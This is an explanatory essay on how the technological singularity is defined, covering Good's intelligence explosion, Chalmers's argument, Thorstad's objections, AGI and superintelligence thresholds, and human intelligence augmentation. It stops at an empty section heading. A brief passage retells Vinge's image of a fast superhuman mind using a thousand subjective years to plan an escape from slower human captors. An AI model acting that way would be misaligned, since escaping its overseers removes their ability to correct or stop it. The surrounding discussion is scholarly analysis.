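# Defining the technological singularity by augmented human intelligence or by artificial general intelligence

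## The origin of the term and the ideas it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition in which greater-than-human intelligence comes to drive events. Writers disagree about how fast the change must be and, more basically, about whose intelligence would cause it. Some mean a machine that surpasses people by itself, others mean people whose minds have been improved by technology, and some would accept either.

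These views differ on whether the singularity has begun once a person with a computer can outthink any person without one, or only once a machine can do so alone. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) guessed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Yet he placed the singularity in the future, most likely between 2005 and 2030. He evidently did not think that beating every unaided person on a test was enough, although he counted such teams as a step on the way.

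### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam recorded the conversation only as a one-sentence paraphrase, which gives no date and doesn't mention minds better than ours.

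Von Neumann's own writing also describes a worry about ordinary human technology outgrowing the planet. *Can We Survive Technology?* argues that the industrial revolution had been safe while it had ever more territory to spread into, and that it ran out of space in the first half of the 20th century.

Vinge kept von Neumann's word but gave the singularity a different cause. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Some later accounts date the coinage to his 1993 essay, ten years too late. He told the interviewer that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same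 thing". Both men expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge's reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans. He was blunter in the 1993 essay, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it we would merely get more technical riches than we could absorb.

The metaphor has also caused trouble. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* gives the standard example, 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. In physics, a singularity is the centre of a black hole. Around it lies the event horizon, the region from which not even light escapes, as the Long Now Foundation explains. Vinge used the black hole as his image in 1983, when he wrote that the coming transition would be as hard to see into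 as the "knotted space-time" at the centre of one. He was describing a limit on what we can foresee, which does not require any quantity to become infinite. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise uses the word loosely, to mean a point where our models break down.

### Nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the word had acquired an unfortunately large number of meanings. He listed nine, with some of their proponents. The last column below adds a test that Sandberg did not apply, which is whether each meaning requires superhuman intelligence or could be satisfied by a world whose cleverest minds are ordinary people.

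| Meaning | Condition | Proponents | Superhuman intelligence required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | No |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake | No |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes |
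| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | Vernor Vinge | Not on this wording |
| F. Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Only in some versions |
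| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs, then instability and crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | No |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | No |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any | No |

Only C and D strictly require a superhuman mind. Fast progress alone would satisfy A and B, and could satisfy E if it were fast enough to make prediction impossible. It would not be enough for G, which requires a crisis, or H, which requires a slowdown, though neither requires a superhuman mind.

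Even the extreme case, I, can come out of a model that contains nobody but ordinary people. Sandberg sets out one by the economist Michael Kremer. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the number of people L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Kremer holds output per head at subsistence, so that any gain in technology turns into more people. He also assumes that more people have more ideas and that new ideas build on old ones, which makes the growth of technology A′ = BLA, where B is a constant. Put the two together and population grows as

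L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L².

A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its own square grows faster than exponentially. It follows a curve of the same shape as 1/x and reaches infinity on a definite date. Real populations cannot become infinite, and world population left the curve in the 1970s. Sandberg thinks such a model may still correctly describe the growth leading up to that date, with some other factor intervening before the quantity becomes infinite.

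Conversely, machines can surpass human intelligence without their progress ever accelerating. If human intelligence stays fixed at X and machine intelligence grows linearly as a + bt, machines overtake humans at time (X − a)/b. Sandberg calls this a linear singularity. Very rapid progress and superhuman minds can therefore occur separately, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

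### Three schools

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had earlier made a coarser division into three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor and futurist Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict when particular technologies will arrive.
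- **Event horizon**, Vinge's school. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind. On the strong version that future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level.
- **Intelligence explosion**, the school of Yudkowsky himself and of the statistician Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

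The threshold of one is important to that last claim. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 others, a single improvement would yield about ten in total, including itself, and then the process would stop. If the average is above one, the process continues until it reaches some physical limit.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, suppose someone forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school holds that the future after that point is unpredictable. The forecaster also assumes that progress continues at human speed, whereas the intelligence explosion school holds that much faster minds would be doing the work.

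Accelerating change does not require superhuman intelligence. The other two schools do, but neither requires that intelligence to belong to a machine. Yudkowsky lists brain-computer interfaces alongside AI. In his example of the feedback loop, people with these interfaces use their improved intelligence to design better ones. An intelligence explosion could therefore, at least in principle, come from humans augmenting their own intelligence.

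Sandberg and Yudkowsky each name Vinge as the advocate of a different definition of the singularity. Rapid change alone can bring about Sandberg's "prediction horizon", but not Yudkowsky's "event horizon". Vinge's own remark about superhumanity favours Yudkowsky's reading. Sandberg's definition is also rather easy to satisfy, since what counts as unpredictable depends on who is predicting. The SF Encyclopedia records the suggestion that some version of the singularity has already happened, because our networked, data-filled lives are beyond anything past versions of our culture could have predicted.

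Later writers have tried to agree on a core meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate one, the intelligence explosion, which he adopted. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that all careful accounts combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. People seem to use the word more variously than that, since Eden considered only careful accounts of a singularity due by about 2050, a restriction that excludes much of Sandberg's list.

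The broader usage is still current. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience that the singularity had begun. By this he meant that AI is speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up, though he also quoted Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the word means the point at which the technology can improve itself. These uses are close to meanings A and B, and two people could accept both announcements and still disagree about whether anything superhuman exists.

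### Intelligence, and what comes after the human kind

"Greater-than-human intelligence" presupposes some idea of human intelligence. Psychologists use the word "intelligence" for differences between people in thinking skill. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* repeats a much-cited definition, "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. The capability is called "general" because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in children's school grades. Researchers have since found it in many populations and cultures.

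The tendency is moderate. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise together exactly. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health project, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.405 between its cognitive tests. Researchers use such correlations to calculate a single general factor, *g*. In the Biobank data, *g* accounted for 40% of the variation in people's scores, which is also the usual figure across the hundreds of studies cited in *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives a figure nearer half for full IQ batteries. Narrower abilities such as memory, and skills specific to one test, account for part of the rest.

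*g* summarises how scores vary among people, but researchers dispute whether a single thing in the brain produces the pattern. A machine's abilities also need not be correlated as ours are. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a population. Testers set the average at 100. On the Wechsler tests they set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so that 68% of people score between 85 and 115, as *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* explains. This limits how high a meaningful score can be. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, only about one person in eight billion, roughly the number alive, would reach 195, and there would be no one to compare with a person who scored 250. Eden accordingly describes superintelligence as the level at which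 IQ stops meaning anything. For his argument, Chalmers assumes a measure that would give any system, human or not, an intelligence value, and admits that a critic could reject the assumption.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A machine could reach this human-level threshold without being better than us at anything. Superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a definition of this kind and, as Yorick Wilks (2019) points out, concedes that it is vague. Intelligence augmentation (IA), which Vinge called intelligence amplification, means increasing what people can do intellectually through tools, interfaces or changes to the brain.

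AGI is by definition a machine, but an enhanced person could in principle count as a superintelligence. Eden found that writers had been using "singularity" for two scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent, which is usually presented as a threat to human existence. In the other, our descendants become superintelligent, which is usually presented as an escape from disease and ageing.

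## The singularity as the arrival of superhuman machine minds

### Good's argument

Most accounts in which software becomes superintelligent descend from Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a passage that Vinge quotes, he also said it was more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

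The definition is stricter than the argument for an intelligence explosion requires. A machine that excelled at design but wrote bad novels would not be ultraintelligent, because it would not surpass us at everything, yet it could still start the explosion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had required only that the machine be good enough to design a better one.

The 1965 version also has a gap. Good's definition compares the machine with people, and a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap for the first step. If people built the machine, it is among the machines people can design, and a better designer should be able to surpass the best of those. Every later step also assumes that the successor's greater intelligence makes it a better designer.

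Writers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. An improvement is recursive only if it raises the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers could form the loop together, so it need not be one program rewriting its own code. The paper also warns that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate such a loop, because the improvements from each cycle must add to the capacity for the next.

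### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is far beyond that, perhaps as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. (He counts brains with non-biological parts as artificial, so an AI+ need not be a machine through and through.) The premises are:

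1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

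Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which we will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, intelligence may have evolved through an extraordinary fluke, and we would still find ourselves on the planet where it happened. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He answers the objection that a simulated brain might lack understanding or consciousness by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

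The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if we can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

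He argues for the third premise by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. The **proportionality thesis** would justify this condition. It is the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

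The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases in intelligence might get exponentially smaller and so approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each increase must have a minimum size, δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether increases of that size will continue. Chalmers accepted this, calling the proportionality thesis the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

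The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A quantity that doubles at every step on one scale rises by a constant amount on a logarithmic one, and an argument that works for the first measure can fail for the second. Chalmers therefore uses only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, though this criterion is rather vague. For critics who reject any single measure of intelligence, he restates the argument without relying on one.

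Take any capacity G that one can compare between systems, such as programming ability. Write G′(x) for the highest level of G that x can give to something it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying for us if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) > G(us), so that we can build something better at G than we are.
- Among the successors, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

Suppose we build the best system we can, and it has δ times our own level of G, where δ is now a ratio greater than one. By the second condition, the best system it can build has at least δ times the G of the best we can build, and so at least δ times its own. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times our level. The argument also requires some capacity H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, that always rises when G increases enough.

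This version requires a machine's abilities to be correlated, which they may not be, though it does not require a general factor like *g*. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

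A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that this is because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains have limits. The form of Good's argument is therefore not enough to show that there will be an explosion, which also depends on facts about the particular capacity. Designing AI may or may not resemble teaching in this respect.

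### Two calculations

An example of runaway growth, which Chalmers takes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and from Yudkowsky, concerns speed. Suppose that human-level machines need two years of their own time to design hardware that is twice as fast. The first generation takes two calendar years. The next thinks twice as fast and takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

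Infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers adds that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent, which multiplies intelligence by 1.1ⁿ over n generations. After ten generations, with about a day and a half of the four years left, the machines are 1,024 times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the last would have to do two years' worth of design work in less than a quarter of a microsecond, during which light travels about 70 metres. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would halt the process, and claims only that speed and intelligence might get far beyond the human level first.

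Any delay that does not shrink as the machines speed up also removes the four-year limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months. If each generation takes a fixed three months longer, the 49 generations take a little over 16 years. Speed would then double roughly every three months without ever becoming infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) requires capability to reach infinity in finite time, so by its strict standard this would be very fast growth but not a singularity. Training might also get faster, as Davidson and colleagues expect.

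In the second example the returns diminish. The first gain in intelligence is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and each is half the one before:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Intelligence levels off at about 21% above where it started, and four generations deliver nearly all of that. However, gains can shrink without intelligence ever reaching a ceiling. If they were 10%, then a half of 10%, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence would grow forever but would need about 620 generations to double. Defenders of the explosion therefore have to show more than that intelligence has no upper limit, since critics can accept this and still argue that growth would be too slow.

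### Thorstad's objections

The most detailed attack on these growth assumptions is the philosopher Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that they would then rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In a model of Bostrom's, by contrast, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

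Thorstad considers the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Defenders reply that the world economy has also accelerated over the very long run, which makes further acceleration less extraordinary. That seems a fair reason to raise the hypothesis's starting probability somewhat, although population growth had also accelerated for a long time before it slowed.

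Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by adding more people and money. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

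He is probably right about that, but progress would not necessarily slow down. Unlike better drugs, which do not create more pharmacologists, better AI software lets the same computers run more, or more capable, AI researchers. The research effort can therefore grow along with the difficulty, and whether progress slows depends on which grows faster.

Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, however fast the rest gets. Research on AI also needs chips, factories and electricity, and Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. These are strong arguments against an explosion that takes hours or days, but weaker ones against an explosion that takes years, because people or machines could work on the slow parts in that time.

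Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance, for example in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept. This is good evidence against inferring intelligence directly from hardware. The claim that improvement is linear is less secure because, as Chalmers warned, it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. More recent trends are also less favourable to Thorstad. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite accelerating results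 on many benchmarks as a sign that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly over time.

Thorstad's most convincing criticism concerns the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that small differences in design capacity lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Without this example, Chalmers has little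 direct evidence for the thesis, though it could still be true.

### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought replace the single loop in Good's argument with three. They estimate the chance that each loop would make progress accelerate once AI had taken over the work, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. They also estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

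| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above | Added room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | – | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Design better chips | Many months to produce a stock of them | About 65% | About 75% | 10⁶ times |
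| Chip production | Use robots to build more chips and factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% | 10⁵ times, and 10⁹ more with all the sun's energy |

They expect AI to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can see their own workflows. Acceleration is least certain in the software loop, but that loop could also run away most suddenly. Acceleration is most certain in chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, but it would be the least sudden because factories take years to build.

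These percentages are judgements, but they depend on a quantity that researchers can try to measure. Let r be the number of times output doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and research effort grows in step with output, each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore speed up if r is above one and slow down if it is below one, the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's chain of improvements. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, whereas at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long and the explosion dies out.

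The value of r already reflects Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find, since harder problems lower it. He and his opponents therefore disagree about how large r is, and estimates fall on both sides of the critical value of one. Even an initial r above one would not settle the dispute, because r could fall as the easier improvements run out.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad with evidence and a mathematical model supporting strong growth. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do. This is a sensible reply to Thorstad, but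 it concedes part of the argument, because a short burst of improvement need not produce anything like AI++.

The model in *Rebooting the singularity* assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful research effort. A reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, whereas science depends on people who disagree. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Her copies could retrain and have new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". How much the copies would differ after separate training and experience is an empirical question that is hard to settle with a thought experiment.

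*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a further objection, about loops in which the same family of models generates the training material, the evaluations and the evidence. Such a loop produces many changes but has no independent signal of which ones are improvements. In formal mathematics, a proof checker provides that signal by rejecting invalid proofs, however confident the model is. Broad self-improvement is harder because the evaluator has to improve too. If this is right, a self-improvement loop would work best in fields where results are easy to check reliably, and superhuman ability could arrive in those fields long before others.

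### From AGI to a singularity

Chalmers's first premise is roughly that AGI will arrive. AGI alone is not a singularity, because getting from AGI to superintelligence also requires his second and third premises. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot design a computer chip or improve a learning algorithm, and a machine that only matched that person would add one ordinary mind to the eight billion people already in the world.

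Present AI systems are already superhuman in many respects, so by the time the first AGI's weakest abilities reach the human median, its strongest will be far above it. Software is also easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, there could be ten billion AI systems for every one running today. A very large number of median minds could do a great deal of work, though they would not be the same as one excellent mind.

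Researchers have tried to make the threshold testable. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of performance, called emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The middle three correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. They rated breadth separately, so a program could be superhuman at one game without being general. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their test on the psychology of human intelligence. They compared AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score.

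Hendrycks's score shows what a system lacks more clearly than the percentile levels do, but the total can mislead. A machine that was perfect on nine abilities but unable to store any new memories would score 90% and be a poor replacement for most employees. The total also stops at 100%, the level of the educated adult, so it can show that a system has reached AGI but not how far it has gone beyond it. The percentile levels continue past the human range, but their comparison group is a problem because the median skilled adult is a more demanding standard than the median human and changes with the task.

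Genewein and colleagues borrow the scale's "competent" level for AGI, somewhat loosely given that difference, and extend the scale with a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). As a rough guide, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because better tools make people more capable, and experts who could use any technology could build an ASI and ask it for the answer. They also considered defining ASI as a system whose performance hardly improves with help from a large group of people, but rejected this partly because it might set the bar much higher still.

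Put side by side, the definitions of a superhuman machine differ enormously:

| Term | Level required |
|---|---|
| AI (Chalmers) | As intelligent as an average person |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human on most cognitive tasks |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | More intelligent than the most intelligent person |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far better than any person at every intellectual activity |
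| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Better than large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually everything |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | As far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse |

A machine that only equalled the best human expert in every field would fail Good's test, since it would not surpass the best physicist at physics. But Genewein and colleagues would arguably count it as a form of superintelligence, because no person has ever been an expert in everything.

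Definitions of the singularity differ on what it requires beyond AGI. Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human minds that drive progress, so a stable world with a few superhuman machines locked in a laboratory would probably not qualify. The intelligence explosion view requires a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI. That loop might even start before AGI, because a system well below the human level overall could, in principle, be good enough at improving AI. Chalmers allows for this possibility but doubts that it is the most likely route.

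### Is a faster mind a superhuman one?

Once a machine has human-level intelligence, the simplest way to improve it may be to run it faster. Vinge asks us to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than we do. In nine hours of their time, we would have about a thousand years to plan an escape. He calls a mind with this advantage weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity requires more than speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

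In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also counts a system as superintelligent if it can do everything a human intellect can do but much faster. He distinguishes this from quality superintelligence, in which the mind is better as well as quick. Genewein and colleagues require speed for ASI, but they also require the system to do better work than the experts. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

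Chalmers's own example makes that assumption look strained. In his 2012 reply, he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. He also conceded that one can separate faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which counts as "intelligence".

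The distinction still has practical consequences. Given enough time, a person could in principle follow any reasoning by a machine whose mind is human-level but faster, but might not be able to follow the reasoning of a higher-quality mind. Speed also helps less when thinking is not the slow part of the job. A chemist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the reaction to finish, and in the loops described by Davidson and colleagues, a fast designer still has to wait for someone to build the factory.

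## The singularity as the enhancement of human minds

Good's intelligence explosion starts when people build a machine that is better at design than they are. It could also start if people became better designers themselves. The idea that technology might help them do so predates Good's 1965 paper by almost a decade.

### Amplifiers and partners

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared intellectual power with muscle power. The Romans may sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when James Watt's steam engine put the forces of nature to work. A workman in the 1950s could control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same 10,000-to-one ratio would raise an IQ of 100 to a million. The figure is only illustrative, because IQ scores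 cannot be multiplied like horsepower.

Ashby proposed to amplify the power of selection. Ideas are easy to generate, since any random process will produce every answer if it runs for long enough. His example was an equation of 13 symbols, each with 50 possibilities, which gives about 2⁷³ possible strings. A child who doodles at random may write the true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. A child who has learned some mathematics writes fewer equations because they reject the false ones.

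A small act of selection can also set off a larger one. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call selects one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two options. A secretary who then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory selects 15.6 bits. Ashby's machine, the homeostat, worked on this principle. It had four boxes of components that disturbed one another, and four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. When they did not, the machine changed its internal connections, using a table of about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles settled. Ashby specified the result and left the machine to find a combination that achieved it. But blind search of this kind soon becomes hopeless. A machine that tested a billion of the 13-symbol strings every second would need about 300,000 years to try them all.

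The homeostat did the selecting alone once its designer had set the target. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an encyclopedia entry based on Ashby's idea, gives the example of a chess computer that makes better decisions than its programmer could. Most people would now call that program artificial intelligence, and it does not enhance the programmer's mind. Intelligence amplification in its original sense therefore included the kind of machine that Good later described.

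In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would keep working alongside the computer throughout. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. Licklider distinguished this partnership from simple tools, which only extend a person's arm or eye, and from automated systems in which the remaining staff do the tasks that engineers were unable to automate.

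Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting. Once he spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, he would have finished the same work almost seven times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). To go faster still, he would have had to think faster. The benefit might have been greater, since he admitted that he often chose projects by how much clerical work they required. He also admitted that one person's diary was a poor sample.

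Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980, which left about five years to develop human-computer symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but he expected those years to be the most creative in history. Someone who defines the singularity by the arrival of superhuman machines could agree with all of this.

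In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed improving the whole system of a person and the language, artefacts and methods in which that person is trained. He abbreviated this system to H-LAM/T. Language here includes concepts as well as words, and artefacts include anything from a pencil to a computer.

He treated these as one system because changing one part changes others. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a pen-shaped reader that could copy any earlier passage. At first, this would just save writers some retyping. But because drafts would be easier to rearrange, writers could also put down thoughts in any order, keep more complicated files and attempt more complicated arguments.

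Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier" because he hoped only to match existing intelligence better to its problems. He later accepted it, but said that he was not trying to increase anyone's native intelligence. "What possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system", he wrote. Without the computer, its users are no cleverer than before, apart from what they have learned. To predict a singularity of this kind is to predict superhuman systems that contain people, which is a weaker claim than predicting superhuman people, who would require changes to the brain.

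### Bootstrapping

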